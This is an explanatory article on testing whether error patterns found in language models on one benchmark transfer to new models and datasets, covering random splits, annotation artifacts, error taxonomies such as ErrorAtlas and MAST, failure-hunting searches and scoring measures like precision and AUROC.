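# Testing whether error patterns found in language models hold for new models and new datasets

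## What an error pattern is and why one benchmark cannot confirm it

An error pattern is a description of how a language model regularly fails. Some patterns describe the inputs on which a model fails, such as questions that contain a negation. Others describe the mistake itself, such as stopping one step short in a chain of lookups. Researchers usually find patterns on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers. A pattern is most useful if it transfers, meaning that it holds unchanged for models or datasets that were not used to find it. Some patterns do not transfer because they are artefacts, produced by one benchmark, grader, prompt or model rather than by a general weakness.

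To identify a model's failures on a benchmark, a grader compares each reply with the answer key. The grader may be a short program, a person or another language model. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) writes the result for item $i$ as $e_i = 1$ if the scoring rule marks the answer incorrect and $e_i = 0$ otherwise. The error rate is the average of these values. A 1 means only that the grader judged the reply to disagree with the key, so it can result from a mistake in the key as well as a mistake by the model. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting, calculation errors and noise in the dataset among the possible causes of a wrong answer on a reasoning test.

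### How researchers find patterns

The oldest method is to read the wrong answers and sort them by hand. This is slow, so the samples are small. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, surveyed ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the errors the model had made. Readers also disagree about which errors belong to a type. When Wu and colleagues asked experts to recreate one group of errors from the same published description, the experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

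Clustering uses software to sort failures into groups. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, recorded which of 18 models passed or failed each of 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and grouped them into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed them. Someone must then describe what the tasks in each cluster have in common (Saban used a language model), and such descriptions are often wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with an image model. They showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures on which the model did badly, asked them to describe each weak spot, and then measured the model's accuracy on a sample of pictures that fitted the description. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 70 (51%) were right, meaning that accuracy was at least 20 percentage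 points below normal. A description that fitted most of the pictures in its group was no more likely to be right than one that fitted few. The pictures used for checking came from the same collection, so about half of the descriptions failed even without a change of dataset.

Researchers can also ask a language model to summarise the failures. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025), a model first explains each failure separately, given the question, the reference answer and the reply. It then goes through the explanations one at a time and assigns each to an existing error type or creates a new one, producing a list of error types with counts. The strongest models' explanations matched those of human annotators for about two thirds of the failures. On a set of biomedical questions, both the human list and the model's list had a category for replies that differed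 from the reference answer only in form. That pattern comes from how the replies were marked and may have nothing to do with biomedical knowledge.

### Three claims about the same pattern

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions, 200 of which contain a negation. A model gets 60 of those 200 wrong (30%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%). A researcher reports that the model has trouble with negation and that the trouble is general. "General" could mean any of three things here.

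- Occurrence: other models, or the same model on other questions, sometimes make this mistake. One clear case is enough to prove it.
- Frequency: the mistake is as common elsewhere as it was here. This is a claim about rates, and a single case says almost nothing about it.
- Prediction: elsewhere too, the presence of a negation marks out the questions that a model is more likely to fail. To check this one has to count the negated questions that the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong.

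The prediction claim can remain true after the frequency claim becomes false. Suppose a newer model fails 3% of negated questions and 1% of the rest. The frequency claim is now false because the mistake has become ten times rarer, but the prediction claim still holds because the model is still three times as likely to fail a negated question as any other.

Wu and colleagues give a real example of the opposite in their study of BiDAF, an older system that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Several experts suspected that BiDAF often chose a distractor, a phrase of the same type as the correct answer, such as the wrong person when the question asked for a person. The errors seemed to support them, since 192, or 5.7% of the total, fitted this description. But BiDAF was right on 79% of the questions whose paragraph contained such a distractor, against 80% of all questions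 whose answer was a name, date or similar entity, so the presence of a distractor barely predicted whether it would fail. Distractors did still cause some of the errors. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen phrase with a meaningless symbol, BiDAF moved to the correct answer in 48% of the 192 cases. Someone who had read only the errors would have had good evidence that this mistake occurs, and could easily have taken it as evidence that a distractor makes failure more likely.

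The claim that matters depends on how the pattern will be used. A user deciding which replies to double-check needs to know whether the pattern predicts errors. A developer deciding where to focus effort also needs to know how frequent those errors are, and a wrong answer can have serious consequences. Johnson and colleagues describe a company that believes its driving system misses stop signs in snow. If the belief is false, the company may needlessly collect snowy photographs, delay a launch in snowy regions, or make the system worse elsewhere while trying to fix it.

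A single occurrence may be enough for a safety evaluator to act on, provided it is a genuine failure. Saban reports that, in a set of 630 recorded attacks on AI agents, the success rate for one class of attack based on a language model's judgments differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate at which the attack actually ran. Saban attributed the difference to the judge. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone would have reported a pattern in its marking as a pattern in the agents' behaviour.

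NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in AI 800-3 (2026) between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST warns that when an analysis blurs different notions of performance, it can be difficult or impossible to base decisions on the results. The distinction also applies to claims about errors.

### Four places to test a pattern

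A source model or dataset is one whose failures the researcher used to find the pattern. A target model or dataset is one the researcher kept out of that search and uses only for the test. The model and the dataset can each be source or target, which gives four possible tests, and each checks the pattern against different rival explanations.

| | Source dataset (items kept out of the search) | Target dataset |
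|---|---|---|
| **Source model** | Makes luck an unlikely explanation. Leaves open a quirk of this model and an artefact of this dataset. | Rules out artefacts that only the source dataset has. Leaves open a quirk of this model. |
| **Target model** | Rules out a quirk of the source model. Leaves open an artefact of the dataset. | Rules out both, if the new model and dataset are truly separate from the old ones. Leaves open any artefact they share. |

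Testing a new model on a new dataset is the most demanding of the four tests, but if the pattern fails there, the result can't show whether the source model, the source dataset, or both were unusual. The two mixed tests, which change only the model or only the dataset, can separate these explanations. If the pattern holds for new models on the source dataset but disappears for the source model on a new dataset, the source dataset is the more likely cause.

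### What a random split keeps

The easiest test uses only the source model and source dataset. The researcher splits the benchmark at random, looks for patterns in one part and checks them on the other.

Checking a pattern on held-out items does protect against luck. Anyone who examines dozens of candidate patterns and reports the most striking will sometimes report a fluke. Repantis and colleagues measured how often this happens with a two-stage procedure. The first stage takes a list of yes/no properties of the items, such as whether the input is long, and compares error rates with and without each property on one part of the benchmark. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the items to see how large a gap chance alone can produce, and keeps the properties whose gaps stand out. In the second stage, each property kept must show a gap of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction,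 on the other part of the benchmark. To measure false findings, they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern could exist. With 41 candidate properties, the first stage still picked out at least one property in 23% of runs, and the check on held-out items cut this to 8.5%.

The check can also miss real patterns when the benchmark is small. In the same configuration, with 115 items, the gap had to reach 46 to 47 points before the procedure confirmed a real pattern in about 80% of simulations. Repantis and colleagues also state that passing the check does not establish causality.

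It does not rule out an artefact. In the invented benchmark, one writer produced all the negated questions from a single template, "Is it not true that ...?" Unknown to the researcher, the writer lost track of the "not" in 50 of them and put the wrong answer in the key. The model actually gets 10% of questions wrong, whether or not they are negated. It makes 15 mistakes on the 150 negated questions with a correct key. On the 50 with a faulty key, it gives the right answer 45 times, and the grader marks all 45 wrong. The total is 60 failures in 200, which is the 30% that the researcher saw.

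If we split the benchmark in half at random, each half receives about 100 negated questions, about 25 of them with a faulty key, and each half shows about 30% errors against 10%. The pattern therefore replicates, and more items would only make it look more certain.

Testing other models on the same benchmark does not help here, and can make matters worse. If a model is wrong on a share $p$ of all questions, and the key is wrong for a share $f$ of the negated ones, the grader will record an error rate on negated questions of

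$$(1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = p + f\,(1-2p).$$

The gap between negated and other questions is then $f(1-2p)$, which grows as the model improves. With $f = 0.25$, the gap is 20 points for the model above and 25 points for a model that never makes a mistake, so negation would look like a weakness that improving the model cannot fix.

Besides the faulty key, both halves have the same writer, who may have chosen harder subjects for the negated questions. They also use the same template, which is worded so awkwardly that people disagree about what a plain "yes" means. The same grader scores both halves, and it might search for the word "no" and misgrade a correct reply that contains it.

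Experiments with real datasets show that this inheritance can be large. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a model on questions by some writers and tested it on questions by others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of unseen writers than on a random split of the same size. On two other datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the cases. When Geva and colleagues moved some of a prolific writer's questions into the training set, accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two of the three datasets that test question answering, so the difficulty of those questions alone does not explain the lower accuracy.

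In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared random splits with fresh samples of similar text on seven tasks. The random splits consistently underestimated the error on the fresh samples. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split, but 45% fewer on new samples. Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets.

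Both studies measured the accuracy of models trained on part of the dataset, and neither tested an error pattern. But the same problem can arise with error patterns, because a researcher who reads half of a benchmark and writes down a rule can fit the habits of the benchmark's writers just as a model can.

### The wording clues of 2018

A discovery about language inference did much to make researchers distrust results from a single dataset. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

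Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier given only the hypothesis. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, and always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI because the workers' wording contained clues to the label. Words such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and added purposes or causes pointed to neutral. Some clues probably came from the worked example in the instructions, which described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and had puppies running "to catch a stick".

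Gururangan and colleagues then retested three strong models of the time on the items that their classifier had got wrong. The best of the three scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the items with usable clues and 72.7% on the others. They concluded that the field had overestimated its success. The result also bears on the invented example, because a model that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction would often be right on SNLI. The benchmark could therefore hide a real weakness with negation, while a faulty answer key can make a model appear to have a weakness that it doesn't have.

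Other datasets had the same problem. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten language-inference datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states more generally that test data from the same distribution as the training data are "insufficient to distinguish between intended and unintended (shortcut) solutions".

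Newer benchmarks have clues of their own. Random guessing would score 10% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a classifier shown only the options scored 41%. Large models can also use such clues, but they don't depend on them entirely. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the science test ARC from the options alone, and models did far better when they could read the question.

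Testing on a second dataset solves this problem only if that dataset lacks the clue. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, then checked which test sets gave the same ranking. Results on the ordinary SQuAD test agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking (rank correlation 0.70). Among datasets of different origin, agreement was higher for TriviaQA (0.81) but much lower for SearchQA (0.25) and NaturalQuestions (0.09). Štefánik and colleagues attributed this partly to shortcuts the datasets share. A target dataset therefore has to differ from the source in whatever might have produced the pattern, which a different name and publisher do not guarantee.

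## Stating a pattern so that it can be tested elsewhere

A pattern has to be defined the same way on every dataset it is tested on. "The model has trouble with negation" is too loose, because it doesn't specify whether "unhappy", "few" or "all except one" counts as a negation. A researcher who decides this after seeing the failures on the new dataset can pick whichever reading makes the pattern hold. If there are five reasonable readings, and each has a 5% chance of fitting the new failures by luck, the chance that at least one fits is about 23%, or somewhat less if the readings overlap.

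The researcher has to fix the definition of the pattern before looking at any results from the new model or dataset. The definition must give one clear answer for each new item or reply. Published patterns come in several forms, which need different preparation.

| Form | Use on a new model | Use on a new dataset | What to fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of inputs | Yes | Yes | Who applies it, and rulings on borderline cases |
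| Category of mistake | After someone labels the new failures | After someone labels the new failures | The list of categories, the instructions and the labeller |
| Program | Yes | Only if the data has the wording or fields it looks for | The code |
| List of items | Yes | No | The items, and the grader that marks them |
| Trained predictor | Yes, if it works without data on the source model | Yes, if the inputs have the same format | The trained weights and the cut-off for "risky" |

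A description of a pattern depends heavily on its reader, although it looks like the easiest form to apply elsewhere. When Wu and colleagues asked experts to recreate a group of errors from one description, the experts' groups differed in size by a factor of three. A program, such as a filter that selects every question containing "not", gives the same result whoever runs it, but this filter would select nothing from a French dataset. A list of items, such as one of Saban's clusters, can be used to test any new model, but it doesn't apply to questions outside the list until someone describes what the items have in common.

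A labeller can assign a category of mistake, such as "stopped one step short", only after seeing the reply, and most studies label only the failures. Those labels are enough to show that a mistake occurs, or what share of the errors it accounts for, but showing that it predicts failure requires labels on the successful replies too.

### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

ErrorAtlas is the largest recent attempt to build a general list of such categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues produced it with a three-step procedure called ErrorMap.

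1. Labelling. A language model (gpt-oss-120b) receives a question, the reference answer if there is one, a wrong reply, and up to three correct replies from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the reply against each point, and gives the first major error a short label. One question asked for every set of positive whole numbers with $a^3+b^3+c^3=2001$. The reply worked out that 10, 10 and 1 fit, but its final answer gave only one of the three possible orders. The label was "Incomplete solution set".
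2. Building categories. The model reads a batch of labels with their counts and proposes categories. It revises them as it reads further batches, then reviews the final list for overlaps.
3. Assigning errors. The model puts each label into the one category that fits best, or into "Other". It can then repeat the last two steps inside a category to create subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas from errors across 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of the failures for each pairing of model and dataset, roughly 7,000 in total, and grouped them into 17 categories. The most common were leaving out a required element (15.6% of the errors), misreading the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%).

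They also report that the categories cover 95.2% of errors, but they measured this on the same 7,049 wrong answers that had produced the categories. The procedure had revised its list until it fit these errors, so a high figure was to be expected. A fairer test would keep the 17 categories fixed and use them to sort errors from a dataset outside the original 35.

Showing that an error pattern transfers requires a claim that new data could contradict, such as "missing elements will account for at least a tenth of the errors". High coverage, meaning that most errors fit some category, is not enough, because a taxonomy whose only category is "wrong answer" covers 100% of errors on every dataset. Within ErrorAtlas, the results on testable claims are mixed. Missing elements appeared in 31 of the 35 datasets and for 82 of the 83 models, but their frequency varied. On three demanding tests of knowledge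 and reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), they made up only 8% of the errors, about half their overall share, while faulty logic made up 35%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran three further checks on the stability of the procedure. First, they showed a second model an error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and the model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is an easy test, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative will often be plainly wrong. Second, they relabelled errors using reworded instructions and compared 100 examples by hand. In 25% of them, the new label named a different error. Third, they rebuilt the list of categories. A larger sample and new wording recovered 88% of the original categories, but a smaller model with half the original sample recovered only 52%, including eight of the ten most common.

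Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that anyone applying ErrorAtlas to new data can skip building the categories and run only the labelling and assigning steps. Because the labels depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, a new test has to use the same instructions and labelling model along with the categories. It also has to use the same rule for what counts as a failure, since some of the 35 datasets award partial marks, and for those the researchers had to choose a score below which a reply was included in the analysis.

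### Categories that recur by definition

One error pattern found on software benchmarks appears to transfer. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which two error types, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86.35% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. The 2026 paper adds that the result held for 23 models on two related benchmarks.

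Python raises a NameError when a program uses a name that nobody has defined, which is a fairly specific mistake. An AssertionError on HumanEval means only that the program ran and returned the wrong value. HumanEval checks a program with lines of the form "assert that this function returns 7 for this input", and Python raises an AssertionError whenever such a line is false. The error is the same whether the model misread the task, forgot the case of an empty list or wrote a minus for a plus. AssertionErrors will dominate for every model that writes code good enough to run, but a benchmark that compared printed output with the expected text would never record one, even for the same faulty program.

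The recurrence across models is real, but almost nothing could have prevented it. It is useful to ask of any category what result on a new model would count against it. If the new model handled empty lists as well as other inputs, that would clearly count against "returns the wrong value when the input list is empty", but hardly any result would count against AssertionError.

The number of categories is also suspect. Arbuzov and colleagues report that published taxonomies usually have 8 to 20 categories, and they take this as evidence that failures within a given field of use fall into a few recurring types. But they acknowledge that the count depends on how finely the researcher divides the errors. ErrorMap's instructions set a maximum number of categories, so its list will be short however varied the errors are.

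### MAST

Outsiders have made more use of MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It covers systems in which several language-model agents divide a task and message each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the taxonomy, based on 150 traces (complete records of a run) from five such systems. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as an agent repeating a step; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and poor verification, such as ending the task too early.

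They then applied the definitions, unchanged, to two systems that had played no part in building them, and measured how well human annotators agreed. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result was 0.79, so the annotators covered 79% of the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

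Unlike anything in ErrorAtlas, this tests the labelling on target systems, but it does not test whether failure modes are equally common across them. Two people can agree perfectly on which runs show a mode, even if it appears in 40% of one system's runs and 2% of another's. Cemri and colleagues found that the mix of failures differed markedly between systems, so MAST gives no reason to expect a mode that is common in one system to be common in the next.

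Later work has used MAST in several ways, only some of which test it. In a post written with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied it to ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks such as diagnosing an outage. They counted 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They also separated fatal modes, such as not knowing when to stop, from messy behaviour that can still end in success, a distinction that is necessary for any claim about prediction.

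*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that investigate incidents. It lists each failure mode's share, such as 11.8% for disobeying the task specification. These shares match those Cemri and colleagues had already published for other systems, so they cannot count as independent confirmation.

Some researchers changed the taxonomy to fit their setting. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts it to single agents that operate a computer. It keeps modes such as premature termination, drops those that need several agents, and reinterprets communication breakdowns as one agent losing track of its own state. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduces the 14 modes to four broader categories. These adaptations are sensible, but their results aren't evidence for or against the original modes. Using fewer categories also didn't guarantee closer agreement. The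 three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* reached a kappa of only 0.62 when each had to name a failure's main category.

An unchanged taxonomy can mislead as well. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which compares ways of letting an agent consult a stronger model, notes that several MAST failure modes require communication between agents. An agent that works alone cannot ignore another agent's message, so the absence of that failure is not evidence of quality. The choice of labeller can also affect the results. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models acting as judges disagreed about the type of failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. A researcher who uses one judge for the source system and another for the target may therefore be measuring the difference between the judges.

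*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) poses the strongest challenge to MAST's coverage. It collected failures from published studies and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of 50 failures randomly drawn from this collection, 39 (78%) could not be expressed in MAST. That number is uncertain, since a cruder method that matched whole categories gave 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures. Much of the gap also arises because the collection includes faults that arise when people build, connect and maintain these systems, whereas Cemri and colleagues read records of runs. Still, the contrast with 95.2% suggests that coverage can differ greatly when someone else chooses the errors.

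In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) changed the setting in another way, by studying agents that work for different people, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's. Some of their 20 failure modes match MAST's, others are new, and three MAST modes have no counterpart among them. In more than 2,500 recorded runs, they found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This finding is well suited to a transfer test, because a single contrary trace from a new system would refute the general claim that agents never do this. So far the only evidence for that claim comes from the runs in which they noticed the pattern.

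### Whether a description is good enough to use

People who rely on a language model need its error patterns described in words, and have to apply them to questions that the researchers never saw. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines where this can go wrong. It starts from an experiment in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people the weak spots of GPT-3.5-turbo. The lessons did not make people more accurate when they answered multiple-choice questions with the model's help.

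One possible explanation was that the model had no weak spots worth teaching. To check, Stringham and colleagues defined two quantities for a group of questions $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in } G}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{failures in } G}{\text{successes in } G}.$$

Coverage here means the share of a model's failures that fall in one group, which differs from the coverage of a taxonomy. They treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model fails at least a third of the group's questions.

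The groups came from labels already in the datasets: the subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the school standards attached to the 4,900 problems in MathCAMPS, a mathematics dataset. Such labels make it easier to test a pattern on new models because they were not designed around any model's failures and can be reused without adjustment. On MathCAMPS, five standards passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one passed for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. Both models had weak spots, but most of those on a list made for GPT-3.5-turbo would not have applied to GPT-4o.

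The MMLU mathematics questions show a drawback of a fixed cut-off. Every mathematics subject met the cut-off for GPT-3.5-turbo, and together they covered 100% of the errors. This result means only that the model was bad at mathematics, and doesn't identify any part of mathematics as worse than the rest.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could use the individual questions to rediscover the groups that had passed. The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the failures and asked what they had in common. Another also supplied successes for contrast, and two more first clustered similar questions. A separate model rated how well the descriptions matched each of these groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and each group's score was its best match. The simplest method averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven combinations of model and dataset. The clustering method that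 Mozannar and colleagues had used never rose above 3.25. Stringham and colleagues judged that a description rated 4 usually has enough detail to use, while one rated 3 often leaves out something essential and can mislead.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Only the best match counts, so adding false descriptions to a method's list does not lower its score, and Stringham and colleagues say they have no automatic way to judge the full list. A transfer test would apply the false descriptions to the new model along with the true ones.

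They ended with a user study of 20 people. Each person saw 20 MMLU questions and said whether they would rely on the model for the answer. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, taken from Mozannar and colleagues, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). Mozannar and colleagues had measured how often people and model together got the right answer. That measure can fail to reflect what people have learned, because a person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer.

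The study is good evidence that people can learn a pattern from a written description, but weaker evidence that they can apply it to new cases. The questions were the same before and after the lesson, and everyone took the lesson, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. The results by subject also show that a description can mislead people. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, which the lesson mentioned, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently matched the questions in these last two subjects to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A written pattern therefore needs examples of what it excludes as well as what it includes.

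### Patterns found by hunting for failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds such exclusions into its method. It generates new questions to find a model's failures and groups the failures into clusters. To get a description of each cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures, some failures from the edge of the cluster, and, for each edge failure, the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help to mark where the weakness ends, which a later tester needs to know.

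The difficulty lies in the numbers that come with the descriptions. ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions that the model has failed and writes variations on them, along with questions on topics it has not yet covered. Each question becomes a point in a tree, and from a parent $u$ the search moves to the child $v$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of questions generated from $v$ that the model has failed, $N$ is the number of times the search has generated a question from that point or its descendants, and $\beta$ sets the weight on little-explored points. The first term makes the search return to points where the model has been failing.

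Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, 31% to 90% of the generated questions led to failures. Rates were high for both proprietary and openly available models, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the failures "reflect intrinsic model weaknesses rather than model accessibility". Accessibility may well make little difference, but a high error rate under this kind of search can't establish an intrinsic weakness, because the search is designed to raise the rate.

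ProbeLLM's comparison with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, shows how much the search contributes to the failure rate. All three methods used the same question generator against the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. When the methods started from MMLU, the model failed 86% of ProbeLLM's questions, 67% of AutoDetect's and 46% of PAIR's. When they started from MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the rates were 90%, 46% and 38%. Each rate therefore reflects both the search and the model. Rates for different models are also hard to compare, because the search produces a different set of questions for each.

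The individual failures may still be real. Huang and colleagues used only questions with checkable answers, and report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the marking. To support a claim about general weakness, though, someone would have to write new questions from the finished description, without consulting the model's past failures, and compare the error rate on them with the rate on similar questions outside the description.

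### Selection by luck and the fresh run

Searching for failures, whether by software or by eye, also tends to pick out places where the model failed more often by chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, sorted into 20 topics of 50, and has a 20% chance of failing each question whatever its topic, so it has no weak topic. Each topic should have about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.8$. Any one topic has only a 6% chance of reaching 15 failures. But the chance that at least one of the 20 topics reaches 15 is $1 - 0.94^{20}$, or about 71%, and the worst topic will have about 15 on average.

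A researcher reading these results would see a 30% error rate on one topic, against 20% overall, and could easily write a convincing explanation of why that topic is hard. If the model then answers the same 50 questions again, the expected number of failures is 10, or 20%.

A list of failed questions is even more exposed to luck. The model fails about 200 of the 1,000 questions on the first run, and on a second run it will fail only about 40 of those 200. More generally, if questions have different chances of failure $p$, with mean $\bar{p}$, the share of first-run failures that fail again is

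$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \bar{p} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar{p}}.$$

The share of first-run failures that recur in a second run shows how concentrated the failures are in particular questions. If every question has the same chance of failing, the variance in that chance is zero and the share equals the overall error rate, 20%. The share rises to 100% when 200 questions always fail and the other 800 never do, which gives a variance of 0.16.

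A rerun can't rule out every kind of luck. If those 200 questions the model always gets wrong are scattered over the topics at random, the worst topic will again have about 15 of them, and they will be the same 15 on every rerun. The excess comes from which questions happened to fall in that topic, so only new questions on the topic will bring the count back to about 10. Questions kept out of the search, as in the random split, can serve as the new ones.

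Before any transfer test, the researcher should fix the pattern and then rerun the source model on all the source questions, with the same prompt and settings. The rerun includes questions the model got right the first time, since it will now get some of them wrong. If a language model did the grading or labelling, it has to repeat that too. The researcher then computes the gap from the new answers alone, because the old ones prompted the choice of pattern.

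One rerun of 50 questions provides little evidence. If a topic must reach 15 failures again to pass, one that was merely unlucky passes 6% of the time, but one with a true failure rate of 30% passes only about 55% of the time. Five reruns give 250 answers. If the topic must now reach at least 63 failures, and each answer is an independent draw, the unlucky topic passes about 3% of the time and the weak one about 96%. When the settings make a model repeat nearly the same answer every time, reruns add little, and most of the evidence has to come from new questions.

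The gap that remains after a fresh run of the old model is the one to look for in a target model or dataset. Without that run, a drop from 15 failures to 10 on a new model would look as if the pattern had failed to transfer, even though the old model would have shown the same drop.

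## Scoring a transferred pattern

To score a fixed pattern on a target, a researcher records whether the pattern flagged each answer as a likely failure and whether the model failed. Several measures can be calculated from the resulting counts.

- The catch rate $r$ is the share of the target's failures that the pattern flags. For a group of questions, it is the same as the coverage that Stringham and colleagues used.
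- The false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of successes that the pattern flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are failures. It depends on the base rate $b$, the share of all answers that are wrong:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + a(1-b)}.$$

A pattern can catch most of the failures on a target dataset and still do little better than random flagging. Suppose it catches 60% of the failures but also flags 55% of the correct answers. If the model gives 1,000 answers and 20% are wrong, the pattern flags 120 of the 200 failures and 440 of the 800 correct answers, so its precision is 120/560, or about 21%. Flagging 560 answers at random would, on average, give a precision of 20% and catch 56% of the failures.

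Precision means little without the base rate. In the earlier negation example, the older model failed 30% of negated questions and 10% of the rest, while the newer one failed 3% and 1%. The table gives scores for negation as a predictor of failure in both models, and for the broad pattern just described.

| | Broad pattern | Negation, older model | Negation, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 14% | 1.4% |
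| Catch rate | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| False-alarm rate | 55% | 16% | 20% |
| Precision | 21% | 30% | 3% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 1.07 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Precision falls from 30% to 3%, although negation still identifies the riskier questions about as well. A reader who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the pattern had failed to transfer. Precision still matters to a user who checks the flagged answers by hand, because finding one mistake now takes about 33 checks instead of three or four.

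AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a pattern that only answers yes or no, it works out as

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(r - a).$$

A measure that needs no cut-off is more useful for patterns that produce a graded risk score, because a cut-off that suits one dataset may not suit the next.

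The transfer ratio is the score on the target divided by the score on the source. For AUROC, one should first subtract 0.5, the score for random guessing, from both scores. A pattern that drops from 0.80 to 0.60 keeps only a third of its advantage over guessing, although the unadjusted ratio is 75%. A ratio of catch rates is even more misleading, because a pattern that flags everything on the target catches every error there.

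### The filters that PALLA learned

In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) turned error patterns into small programs, then measured how many of other models' failures those programs caught. Their method, PALLA, first collects outputs from one model. A checking tool, such as a compiler, marks each output as valid or invalid, and PALLA groups the invalid ones by cause. It then gives each group, along with some valid outputs, to a larger model (GPT-5.4-mini), which writes short Python functions to recognise the errors.

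Each function is a prefix filter, which reads an output from the start as the model generates it and triggers once the text looks bound to fail. PALLA keeps a filter only if it triggers on some invalid outputs and on no more than 1% of valid ones, both among the source model's own outputs and in a separate set of valid examples. If a filter fails this check, the larger model receives the reason and can revise the filter a limited number of times.

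PALLA runs three rounds of this, because blocking the common errors changes which errors remain. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote TypeScript, the first round of filters cut one kind of syntax error from 260 of 500 programs to 7, while another kind of error rose from 23 to 51.

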